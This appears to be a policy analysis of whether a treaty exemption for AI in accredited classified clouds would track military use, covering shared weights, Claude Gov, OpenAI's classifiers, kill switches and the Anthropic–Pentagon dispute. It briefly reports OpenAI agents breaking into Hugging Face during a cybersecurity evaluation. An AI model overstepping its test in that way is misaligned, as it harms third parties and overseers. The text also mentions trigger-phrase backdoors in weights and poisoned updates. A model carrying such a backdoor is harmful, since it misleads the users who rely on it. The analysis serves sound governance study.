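The controls are designed to keep information confidential, accurate and available to the right people. The guide has no requirements specific to AI models, their weights or their behavior. An assessor can establish that a service encrypts its data and records who logs in without checking whether the model running on it gives false answers, helps users design weapons or ignores instructions.

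Who is responsible for a model's security depends on how the customer gets the model. If a company offers it as a finished service, the provisional authorization covers the whole service, including the application that delivers the model's answers. If the customer rents servers and loads the weights itself, the model is part of the customer's system and comes under the authority to operate. The cloud guide does not call for tests of the model's behavior, though the official who grants that authority could demand them and other Defense Department policies may call for them.

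A few of its requirements come close to covering the model itself. Companies must have a plan for keeping counterfeit parts and software with "malicious logic or code" out of their supply chains. One could read this to cover tampered model weights, such as those of a model trained to give bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears. But the usual scans for malicious code would probably miss the tampering, because it would be spread across numbers that look like any others. The department can also try to break into a level 6 service at any time, by any method it chooses. Testers might include attacks on the model, such as getting it to reveal one user's data to another, but they don't have to.

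The rules on changes leave a similar gap. A company must report any change that is likely to affect the system's security, and an outside assessor must then examine it. If a company replaced a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents with a version that answers freely, it could argue that security had not changed because the servers, users and encryption were the same. DISA might disagree, but the guide's definition does not settle the matter. GPT-5.2 did not exist when Microsoft's AI service was approved for Secret and Top Secret work, so that accreditation cannot have been a judgment on the model, though officials may have examined it before it was added.

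This limits what other governments can infer from an accreditation. They could take it as fair evidence that an exempt copy of a model was hard to steal and that only approved people could use it. But if the treaty required developers to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the accreditation would be no evidence that anyone had run that test.

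## The same weights inside and outside classified clouds

A cloud's accreditation does not record which weights run there, so it cannot show whether a classified cloud and a commercial one hold the same model. The public evidence comes mainly from company announcements, court filings and press reports. It suggests that some models in classified clouds seem to be the same ones on general sale, that others are variants tuned for government customers, and that there is a plan to train models further on classified data.

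### Models under their commercial names

Microsoft announced GPT-5.2 for its Secret and Top Secret clouds under the ordinary product name and mentioned no government version. Amazon had already done the same with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* recommended the model for Top Secret work partly for its coding gains, which would appeal to any customer. Oracle offers xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast in its Top Secret regions.

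The simplest explanation is that agencies are running the commercial weights. Microsoft's government customers had asked for faster access to advanced models, and building a separate version would have taken longer. But none of the three announcements states that the files are identical. A company can change the weights behind a service without changing the product name. It might fine-tune them, or compress them by storing each number less precisely so that the model fits on the available chips. A compressed copy usually gives similar answers, but it is a different file. Only someone with access to both copies could compare the files' fingerprints to see whether they match.

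Oracle's announcement is unclear even about where the model runs. Oracle promises dedicated computers that only the customer can reach, but also describes Grok as "hosted on the xAI platform". If that meant xAI's own servers, the instance would be outside the Top Secret region and the environment boundary would not exempt it. The phrase was more likely left over from a description of Oracle's ordinary service, since users in an isolated region could not send questions to xAI.

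The question is easier to answer for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. Two companies with new classified agreements, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, make open-source models, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, has called such models a priority. If an agency installs published weights unchanged, outsiders can study them without access to the classified cloud. They still need to know which weights the agency chose and whether it has since tuned them.

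### Variants tuned for government

Claude Gov is the best-documented variant. The Defense Department has used it since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, so they presumably began with something closer to the commercial model. Anthropic said when it announced the Claude Gov models that they refuse less and are better at reading intelligence documents and at languages that matter to national security.

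A later court filing, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), attributes the improved handling of classified material to training, so the models differ from commercial Claude in their weights and not only in the filters around them. Anthropic need not have trained them on classified documents, because a developer can use invented examples to teach a model to accept a page marked "Secret".

Government variants can also serve civilian users. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. A treaty that exempted "government versions" of models would exempt a court clerk's use of Claude Gov for research. Under the environment boundary, the clerk's instance would be exempt only if it ran in a cloud accredited at the required level.

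A special name doesn't prove that the weights are different. In 2026 the Defense Department added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok to its unclassified tools, at Impact Level 5. Fortune (2026) quotes a press release that describes "a familiar commercial experience" tailored to the military. ChatGPT Mil could have specially tuned weights, or it could be the commercial model with separate data storage.

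### Training on classified data

A model can use a secret document without being trained on it. If an analyst pastes in an intelligence report, or the software retrieves one from a database, the text becomes part of the prompt and the weights don't change. Training on the report would change the weights, and later users might get answers based on it without opening the report.

In March 2026 the Defense Department was planning to let companies train AI models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. A copy of a company's model would be trained on the data in an accredited data center. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, the department planned to test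 how well models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

A model trained on secret records could give better answers about events missing from the public record, as Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* points out. The suggested order of work resembles advice from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, which recommends first tuning a model on unclassified military texts so it learns how to structure a brief.

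These reports describe a plan and do not show that training on classified data had started, though Oracle advertises servers in its classified regions as suitable for large-scale AI training. Officials had previously allowed companies to train older image-recognition models for the military, but training large language models on secret text would be new.

### How quickly new models arrive

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treats old models as a military weakness. The Department of War (2026) orders its AI office to arrange deliveries from developers so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and it makes the ability to meet this schedule a primary criterion for buying models. The rule doesn't guarantee that every new model will reach every network within a month. It also doesn't single out classified networks,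 but the strategy calls for leading models at all classification levels.

Thirty days leaves little time to make a heavily modified military version, so the rule will probably keep the weights inside classified clouds close to those outside. Other parts of the strategy could make them differ. The department wants models free of usage policies that limit lawful military work, and contracts that permit "any lawful use". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* predicts conflict with the safety guardrails on commercial products and says companies may need two product lines. A company could meet some of these demands by changing its contract or removing a filter, without changing the weights. If the model itself refused too many military requests, the company would probably have to retrain it.

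In June, the White House evidently still saw a gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing to close it.

#### The eight-company agreements

The Department of War's May agreements covering its classified networks are with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was now approved for Impact Levels 6 and 7. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* was more cautious, because the department had not clarified whether all eight already had full authorization or some were still seeking it. That caution seems right, because signing an agreement does not itself grant accreditation.

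Some of the eight companies mainly develop models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also host models made by others. One model can therefore reach classified users by several routes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was in Microsoft's classified clouds more than a month before OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department for classified work. The setup around the weights may depend on which company delivers them.

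#### Replacing Claude

The department has also shown that it can replace the models on its classified networks. Of the models from its first four AI suppliers, only Claude was in use there until the dispute over contract terms. In March 2026 officials ordered its removal within 180 days. By September the department had moved most of its classified work off Claude, and Michael expected to finish by the end of that month, according to Vincent. Work on Maven, a military data-analysis system built by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier, and its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

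The models running on these networks were replaced over time. Under the environment boundary, each new model would have become exempt as soon as it began running on the same networks, with no new decision about whether it was military.

### Two instances with identical weights

Anthropic's lawsuits against the government offer the best evidence of how two instances of the same weights would differ if an insurer ran one and a military planning office ran the other. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, partly on the theory that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation.

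On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found one of the designations unlawful. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, ruling that Hegseth had stayed within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials had urged the appeals court to reconsider.

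Much of the technical detail comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector work, who had an interest in denying that the company could interfere. The government had just as strong an interest in showing that it could, but submitted no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model. The district court treated the main facts as undisputed. These facts concern Claude Gov, whose weights differ from commercial Claude's. But filters, logs and access are separate from the weights, so they could differ in the same way even if the weights were identical.

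#### Filters and monitoring

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, according to the district court. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The effects of the training are part of the weights, but the other two layers have to be set up again for each deployment.

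On the department's systems, Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. The monitor cannot block anything or change the model's behavior. The usage policy there permits some work that the commercial policy does not, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still includes the two bans that are at the center of the dispute, but only as contract terms. Anthropic cannot enforce them technically or directly see how the department uses the model.

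OpenAI, by contrast, runs its own safety system around the model under the February 2026 agreement described in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The system includes classifiers, smaller programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden kinds. OpenAI can update the classifiers, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are involved in the work. It offers the models only through a cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone.

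OpenAI says that keeping its models in the cloud and using classifiers will let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. This comes from OpenAI's own account of the contract, published the day after the deal. The account doesn't explain how the classifiers would work on a network cut off from OpenAI's offices, though cleared staff could operate them from inside. The cloud-only rule is also a weaker barrier than OpenAI suggests, because a model in a distant data center could in principle direct a weapon over a reliable data link.

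Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said whether OpenAI's classifiers cover the model copies in Microsoft's classified clouds, and Microsoft's announcement of GPT-5.2 lists better safety guardrails for classified deployments as future work. Two instances of the same OpenAI model might therefore have different filters, even though both run in accredited environments.

The environment does not fully determine the filters outside classified networks either. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, found that commercial Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make the model suit the agency's work. The court did not say whether they changed the filters or the model, but a commercial customer with good reasons can evidently get different limits.

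#### Users and logs

The insurer can give any employee access, but all users of the planning office's instance need a clearance for the network. The developer's contract may narrow the group further. OpenAI's agreement, for example, excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement. Other cleared users on the same network could still have access, so an inspector could not determine the permitted users from accreditation alone.

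The two instances may differ less in what the developer can see. AWS states that Bedrock, its service for running AI models, does not store customers' questions, use them to improve models or share them with the models' developers. It presents this as a feature of Bedrock in general, so an insurer that used Claude through Bedrock could keep its questions from Anthropic much as an intelligence agency can.

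An inspector would see a larger difference. If the insurer keeps its own logs, a court or regulator can normally order it to hand them over. The planning office's logs are likely to contain classified information, because users paste it into their questions, and a foreign inspector would have no right to read them. Someone with access to both instances could confirm that the weights matched, but that would not show how the office used them.

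#### Updates

Anthropic cannot patch the Claude models on the department's systems. According to the district court, the company instead trains a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic answers questions about the results but does not run or supervise the tests.

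So officials examine the model, even though the cloud accreditation guide does not require it. The court's description covers performance, drift and hidden biases but doesn't establish whether anyone tests for dangerous skills such as weapon design.

The insurer may therefore get a new version while the planning office is still testing it, and the two instances will differ for a few weeks, or longer if the department rejects the new version. The 30-day target would shorten this period but not eliminate it. During that time, the copy inside the classified cloud would lack any safety improvement in the new version.

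The government also shifted its argument from the risk of Anthropic's access to the risk of its updates. On March 17, 2026, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off around the time of an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers later warned of a "poisoned" update. The district court saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage and noted that many software suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. The technical point is still sound, because a developer with no access to a classified network shapes how the model behaves there by training its weights.

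#### Who can switch an instance off

Anthropic could stop serving the insurer directly, or its safeguards could intervene. The company cannot access, alter or shut down the planning office's copy. It can end its contract or decline to supply another model, but the old copy would keep working. During the dispute, the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after declaring the company a risk.

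Claude reached the department's classified networks under a 2024 deal in which Palantir ran the secure software and Amazon ran the cloud, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's cleared staff could presumably turn off the servers without Anthropic's consent. For the insurer, too, control may be split between a developer and a cloud company. The main difference is that the developer can lose all direct control of the copy inside the classified cloud.

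In June 2026 the White House tried to make that loss of control a general rule. In a memorandum, it told national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that people depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations sums up the central demand as a ban on "kill switches", with loss of the contract as the penalty.

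The sentence could be read in two ways for filters like OpenAI's. If the approval requirement applies only to modification, companies may be barred from blocking a mission system's use even with the government's consent. If it applies to the whole list, officials can approve a filter in advance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* supports the second reading, since it allows a company to disable, degrade or modify a system with prior approval. OpenAI's contract might count as that approval, but the company's "full discretion" over its safety system could still be a problem if OpenAI tightened a classifier without asking.

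As the companies have described their setups, Anthropic's fits the June memorandum more easily than OpenAI's. Anthropic had no way to interfere with a running model, while OpenAI kept control of the filters around its models. The department objected to Anthropic mainly over trust and the terms of use.

A contract can forbid a cloud company to use a kill switch, but a company whose employees maintain the servers will nearly always be able to stop them. Agencies could reduce this risk by keeping spare copies of the model with a second supplier or running it on their own hardware, and the memorandum's preference for several suppliers would help. Under the environment boundary, "the operator" of an exempt instance may therefore be an agency, a cloud company or both, and the accreditation does not determine which of them can stop it.

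### Why weights enter more easily than they leave

Commercial weights are unclassified when they enter a classified cloud, and the original file stays on the developer's servers. Bringing a file into a Secret network takes work, but it doesn't expose any secrets. The January strategy is meant to make these transfers faster, with a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

Moving a model out of a classified cloud is much harder if it has been trained on classified data. MIT Technology Review, excerpted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warned that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the model. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data and can also reveal facts in different words, so a user without the right clearance might learn a secret by asking an innocent question.

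An official can black out the sensitive lines of a classified document before releasing it, but nobody can do that with billions of weights, because a fact is not stored in one readable place. Testers can ask the model thousands of questions and find no secrets, but a different question might still produce one. The safe course is to classify the new weights at least as highly as the most sensitive data used to train them. If the developer wants a commercial version, it can train the original weights on unclassified data.

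The same problem arises between classified networks. The June memorandum orders agencies to set up exchanges for AI models and data across several separate networks. Agencies could fairly easily move a model trained only on Secret data to a Top Secret network, but they could not safely move one trained on Top Secret data down to a Secret network, even though a boundary set at Secret would exempt it on both networks.

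Unmodified weights, by contrast, still match the commercial file even after an instance has answered questions about secret documents for a year. Officials would be reluctant to release the drive that held them, since it might also contain logs, but they don't need to because the developer has the same weights outside. A model tuned inside the cloud on unclassified satellite images is an intermediate case. Its weights contain no secrets from those images, so officials could approve its release if they were sure that nothing classified had entered the training data.

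Information can also leave a classified cloud without the weights. The department gives Anthropic feedback on new models, and other developers presumably get similar feedback. An official might report, without revealing anything secret, that a model misreads a certain kind of map. The developer could then fix the fault in its next commercial release, and the insurer would benefit from a test run on a classified network.

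## How well the environment tracks military use

Since the same weights can run inside and outside a classified cloud, the environment boundary works only if the place where an instance runs is a good guide to what people do with it. A treaty could draw the line in two places. A level 6 line sets L at Secret, so it exempts Secret and Top Secret environments. A level 5 line would also exempt clouds that the Defense Department has approved for its more sensitive unclassified work. The two lines give these results in some hard cases:

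| Case | Kind of work | Level 6 line | Level 5 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work on GenAI.mil | Military, much of it routine | Under the treaty | Exempt |
| Unclassified weapon design in a contractor's commercial cloud | Military | Under the treaty | Usually under the treaty |
| Cheap attack drone with no secrets aboard | Military | Under the treaty | Probably under the treaty |
| Diplomats' questions in a Secret cloud | National security, not military | Exempt | Exempt |
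| Benefit claims in a level 5 cloud | Civilian | Under the treaty | Exempt |
| Safety test of a commercial model on a classified network | Disputed | Exempt | Exempt |
| OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer | Mixed | Exempt | Exempt |

### Military work outside the line

GenAI.mil is the biggest case. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel had used the platform as of September 2026, and about 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure from another senior official. The number of users in one week can't exceed the total who have ever used the platform, so either the lower figure was out of date or the officials were counting different things. By comparison,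 a little over 100,000 people use Maven, the military data-analysis system, which runs at least partly on classified networks.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are all approved at level 5. The department intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. An army loses little if a treaty requires accident reports about a tool for travel forms. Planning is more sensitive, even when the plans are unclassified, but an exemption that starts at level 6 leaves both uses under the treaty, and one that starts at level 5 exempts both.

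Personnel also use the platform for more than drafting. Harper reports that they have built 100,000 agents with it, although an official complained to Vincent in September of being unable to build any, so access may vary. An agent that reorders supplies on its own can cause accidents that a chatbot can't. That makes it a better candidate for treaty duties, but a military would also be more anxious to shield it.

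Contractors do military work on commercial clouds too. An engineer at a missile maker might use a model to refine the shape of a fin. If the drawings are Secret, the work has to stay on a network the government has approved for Secret information, possibly the contractor's own, and both lines exempt it. If the drawings are controlled but unclassified, a standard clause in defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, has long let contractors keep them in a commercial cloud with security equivalent to FedRAMP's old Moderate rating. Level 5 starts from FedRAMP's most demanding controls, so neither line exempts the work unless the contractor pays for a more secure cloud than the clause requires. A startup that is designing a drone with its own money and has no defense contract yet may use the same cloud service as an insurance firm. The EU AI Act's test of purpose could exempt both the missile maker's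 and the startup's work wherever it ran.

#### Drones and other field hardware

Some military models don't run in a cloud. A drone that has lost its radio link can use only a model that runs on its own hardware. OpenAI's agreement with the department keeps its models off such hardware, but an army could compress an open-weight model to fit on a drone's processor. The Impact Levels rate cloud services, so they wouldn't cover that model.

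The draft rule covers more than clouds, and the Defense Department grants authorities to operate to the computers in weapons as well as to office networks. A fighter jet's mission computer that holds Secret data could therefore qualify under either line. A cheap attack drone probably wouldn't, because its operators expect some drones to crash in enemy territory and so have good reason to keep secrets off them.

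The rule could thus exempt the jet but leave the drone under the treaty, and foreign inspectors might then ask to see how the drone's model picks targets. The US definition of a national security system avoids this because it covers any equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Drones may run only a few of a country's AI instances, but a government that relied on drones would probably refuse to sign a treaty that did not exempt them.

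### Civilian work inside the line

Civilian agencies handle Secret information too, and the level 6 separation rules let them share a cloud with the military. Besides the diplomats, a Treasury official might use a Secret cloud to trace money for a sanctions case. Both lines exempt this work. The test for classifying information is harm to national security, so nearly everything that has to be in a Secret cloud has some connection to it. Most of this civilian work should therefore be exempt if the treaty covers national security along with defense in its exemption, as the EU AI Act does, but exempting it is a mistake if the treaty means to exempt only military work.

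This argument doesn't work for level 5, which any federal agency can use for unclassified information. A benefits office that ran its claims model in a level 5 cloud would escape the treaty, even though a treaty on rights would be meant to protect people whose claims the model wrongly rejected. The exemption would be even wider if the drafters based it on the type of information instead of Defense Department approval, because tax and health agencies also hold controlled unclassified information, and some of them keep it on systems that the Defense Department has never assessed.

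#### Safety tests on classified networks

The government also tests commercial AI on classified networks to find out whether it is dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center models with safeguards reduced or removed. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

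Some of these tests have to be secret, because testers can't check whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon without writing down part of the right answer. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, was working with Anthropic on a tool to detect when an AI gives out dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons (Salem 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company*). The tool is meant to protect the public, but the people who know what it should detect work for a weapons program.

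Tests of models' hacking skills are harder to classify as military or civilian. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a classified process for measuring these skills in commercial models, which a presidential order set up in June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The tests are military if classification depends on who runs them, because the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department. Judged by their purpose, they look more like product safety tests, since they could help protect hospitals and banks from attack.

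Both lines would exempt a test instance on a classified network, which could be a serious loss. A model without safeguards may be more dangerous than the version on sale, and tests can go wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing AI models’ hacking skills weeks after such breaches, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

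A closed network would make a similar escape harder. If one happened anyway, the treaty would give other governments no right to a report, and they could hardly count on getting one voluntarily. The administration has withheld key documents about the framework even from an American nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The developer would still have a duty to test the weights despite the exemption, but other governments might know least about the riskiest tests.

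### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The U.S. Department of Energy has classified networks that are outside the Impact Level scale. Its order *Department of Energy Cybersecurity Program* (2024) designates all the department's classified systems as national security systems. These systems follow the requirements of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules across the US government, but the department's own officials authorize them and can attach conditions. The joint Navy and Energy Department program for naval reactors applies the order as its director thinks appropriate.

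The draft rule includes the Energy Department's classified networks, where the United States does much of its nuclear weapons work, because the rule accepts any department's accreditation. Exempting the whole department would be far too broad, since it also includes the Bonneville Power Administration, which sells electricity from dams.

The best-documented AI on these networks is OpenAI's o3 on Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos. The NNSA (2025) and OpenAI, in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), have both confirmed the arrangement. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine. In its first year, before it moved to a classified network, scientists used Venado to study materials, disease treatment and energy grid resilience. Besides the plutonium studies, the work planned for it since then includes "effective guardrails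 against biological threats", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Plutonium research helps maintain nuclear weapons, so it is easy to call military. The work on biological threats resembles CAISI's safety tests. A line at either level 5 or level 6 would exempt both if the network is authorized for Secret information, because the rule can't separate two projects on one machine. Los Alamos also reports hundreds of uses of OpenAI models across the national laboratories. Under a level 6 line, the treaty would still cover any that run on unclassified systems. Under a level 5 line, their status would depend on whether the drafters treated Energy Department approval as equivalent to Defense Department approval.

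The laboratories may also train models inside the accredited boundary. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have built a prototype for federated learning, a method that trains one model on data held at several sites. An NNSA program director quoted in Sandia Lab News expects the agency will need to train and retrain models on its classified data. The draft rule exempts "an instance" while it runs, which leaves the status of a training run unclear. To limit training everywhere, drafters would have to say so explicitly.

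### Coverage and purity

A boundary can wrongly leave military work under the treaty or wrongly exempt civilian work, so a separate measure for each error is useful. Coverage is the share of military instances that fall inside the boundary, and purity is the share of instances inside the boundary that are military.

There is no public count of instances, so this example uses invented numbers. A country's military runs 1,000 instances: 250 at level 6 or above, 700 at level 5, and 50 on field hardware with no accreditation. Its civilian agencies run 100 instances at level 6 or above and 400 at level 5.

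| | Level 6 line | Level 5 line |
|---|---|---|
| Military instances inside the line | 250 | 950 |
| Civilian-agency instances inside the line | 100 | 500 |
| Coverage | 250 / 1,000 = 25% | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| Purity | 250 / 350 = 71% | 950 / 1,450 = 66% |

The level 5 line looks better on these numbers because it nearly quadruples coverage for a small loss of purity. That result depends on counting everything a military does as military, including the routine administration that US law leaves out of its functional definition of a national security system. If 600 of the 700 military instances at level 5 do such routine work and are no longer counted, 400 military instances remain. The level 6 line covers 250 of them, or 63%, and its purity is still 71%. The level 5 line covers 350, or 88%, but its purity drops to 24%, because 1,100 of the 1,450 instances it exempts either do routine military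 administration or belong to civilian agencies.

The results depend just as much on what is counted. In a data center, one instance can serve many people, but every drone that carries a model needs its own copy. If the country in the original example had models on 10,000 drones instead of on 50 pieces of field hardware, coverage would fall to 2% under the level 6 line and 9% under the level 5 line, even if its clouds ran the same number of instances as before. Counting users instead would give GenAI.mil a very large weight and the drones almost none. Weighting each instance by the harm it could do would make more sense than counting instances or users, but governments would have to agree on the weights.

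Neither measure shows how much of a country's AI stays under the treaty. If the country also had 50,000 commercial instances, all outside both lines, the level 5 line would exempt only about 1% of its nonmilitary instances. That 1% might still include the models that help decide who gets a visa or a disability payment.

Coverage under a level 6 line will probably rise. Harper reports that the department plans to extend leading models to its Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs, which restrict information more tightly than a clearance alone does. If 300 of the level 5 military instances in the original example moved to a Secret cloud, the level 6 line's coverage would reach 55% and its purity 85%. A lack of hardware may limit such moves, because a Secret cloud needs dedicated machines and the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has warned that the department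 is short of computing capacity.

### Does accreditation make military AI easier to recognize?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why states agree to limit some dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, but not others. They compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by integration, meaning how deeply a technology is embedded in both military organizations and the civilian economy.

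If military and civilian uses look alike, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also highly integrated, those inspections can expose military secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology with both problems is especially hard to control, because an inspection thorough enough to detect a violation may reveal more than the inspected state can accept.

Military and civilian AI work can use the same model weights and run on the same chips, and armies buy their models from the same companies that supply civilian customers.

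An accredited environment does little about the first problem. It gives officials a clear way to sort their own instances, but only by how secret the information is. A foreign inspector who knew that a room had Secret accreditation could infer that its users were probably doing government work that mattered to national security. The inspector still couldn't tell a diplomat's instance from a war planner's, or know whether someone had moved an unclassified civilian project into the room to avoid the treaty.

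The accreditation boundary does more for the second problem, protecting military data during inspections. Because a level 6 cloud has its own hardware and a closed network, a state could let inspectors into the commercial side of a data center with less risk that they would see military data. Drawing the boundary at level 5 would give weaker protection, because the rules on physical separation at that level are unsettled. At either level, shared model weights would still connect the two sides, however well the hardware is separated.

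### The case for a narrow exemption

A drafter could prefer the level 6 line even if it misses most military AI. If the exemption is meant to keep foreign inspectors away from war plans and intelligence, it doesn't need to cover every instance a soldier uses. The 25% coverage in the example would then be a strength, because the treaty would still apply to the other 750 military instances, many of which do the same office work as a business.

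The United States already has a similar exemption at home. OMB's 2025 memorandum applies its safeguards to the Defense Department's AI but exempts AI in national security systems. But accepting rules from the White House is much easier than accepting them from other countries. Graham reports that the department's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong approach. A treaty wouldn't be unilateral, since it would bind other states too, but the remark suggests how officials might react to a proposal to leave most of their AI outside the exemption.

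Some unclassified work is also unsafe to reveal. One request for spare parts reveals little, but the logs of a million users could show which units were preparing to move. The narrow exemption also does not cover the drone, whose model a military might want to protect even if it held no classified data.

How much these objections matter depends on what the treaty requires. A military could report that a model used for office work had caused a serious accident, or show that its supplier had tested the weights, without handing over anyone's prompts. If the treaty let inspectors read the logs, defense ministries would have good reason to demand an exemption reaching down to at least level 5, which would also exempt civilian agencies on the same clouds.

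## Do shared weights make the boundary meaningless?

Wherever the drafters set L, copies of the same commercial model can end up on both sides of the line. A critic could argue from this that the boundary is meaningless:

1. The same weights run inside and outside the accredited environment.
2. What a treaty needs to govern is a property of the weights, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.
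3. Putting a copy inside leaves the copy outside unchanged.

If all three premises are true, the drafters face a dilemma. If the exemption covers only the copy inside the classified cloud, the treaty still covers the weights through the civilian copy. The developer must then test them and disclose the results, which apply equally to the military's copy, so the exemption frees the military from very little. If the exemption covers the weights themselves, the civilian copy is exempt too, and any developer could take a product out of the treaty by supplying one copy to a Secret cloud.

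The environment boundary exempts only "an instance" of a model, so the civilian copy remains subject to the treaty. An exemption for "models used by the armed forces" would cover the civilian copy too. The remaining objection is that exempting only instances gives a military too little to be worth negotiating over. The strength of that objection depends on how sound the three premises are.

### Copying leaves the original in place

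The third premise is true of any computer file. When staff copy a model's weights into a Secret cloud, the developer still has the file, and so does every data center that serves the model to businesses. Nuclear material is different, because a kilogram that moves to a weapons program is missing from the civilian stock.

But copying also limits the harm an exemption can do. When a military copies a model into a classified cloud, the treaty still covers the copies outside it. An insurer that runs the same model has the same duties as before, and evaluators can still test the weights it uses. The exemption can remove a model from the treaty entirely only if no copy runs outside the classified cloud.

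### Models that run only inside

The first premise is false for some models. When Anthropic launched Claude Gov, every customer's copy was on a classified network, so an exemption for networks accredited at Secret or above would probably have covered all of those copies.

The treaty would still have covered the variant in part. Unless a developer does all its work on classified networks, it has to run a new model on its own computers to build and check it, and the exemption would not cover those instances. Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. Other governments could insist on such testing if the treaty required it for every model a developer ran, not only for models on public sale.

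How much a test of commercial Claude would reveal about Claude Gov depends on what the test measures. Training a model to refuse less changes which requests it answers but should leave most of its knowledge unchanged. So if evaluators measured what the commercial model could do with its refusals removed, the result should roughly hold for Claude Gov, but a measurement of how often it refused dangerous requests would not. If an agency had trained a variant on secret weapons research, no test of the commercial model would show what the variant had learned from it.

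A government could also commission a model that is trained and run only on its classified networks. The boundary might then exempt the entire model. The shared-weights argument does not apply here, because there is no civilian copy. But other states would have more reason to worry about this model than about a shared one, since nobody outside could test the weights or perhaps even know that they existed.

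### What treaty duties attach to

The second premise, that a treaty needs to govern a property of the weights, is true of only some duties. A model's knowledge of how to grow a pathogen is in its weights, but the harm it can do also depends on who can use it. Just Security, an online journal of security law, points out that an adversary may not need the weights to benefit from a model. Someone in a restricted country could try to get missile guidance code from a public chatbot. Restrictions on the weights don't remove that risk, but filters and limits on who may log in can reduce it, and the operator sets those separately for each instance.

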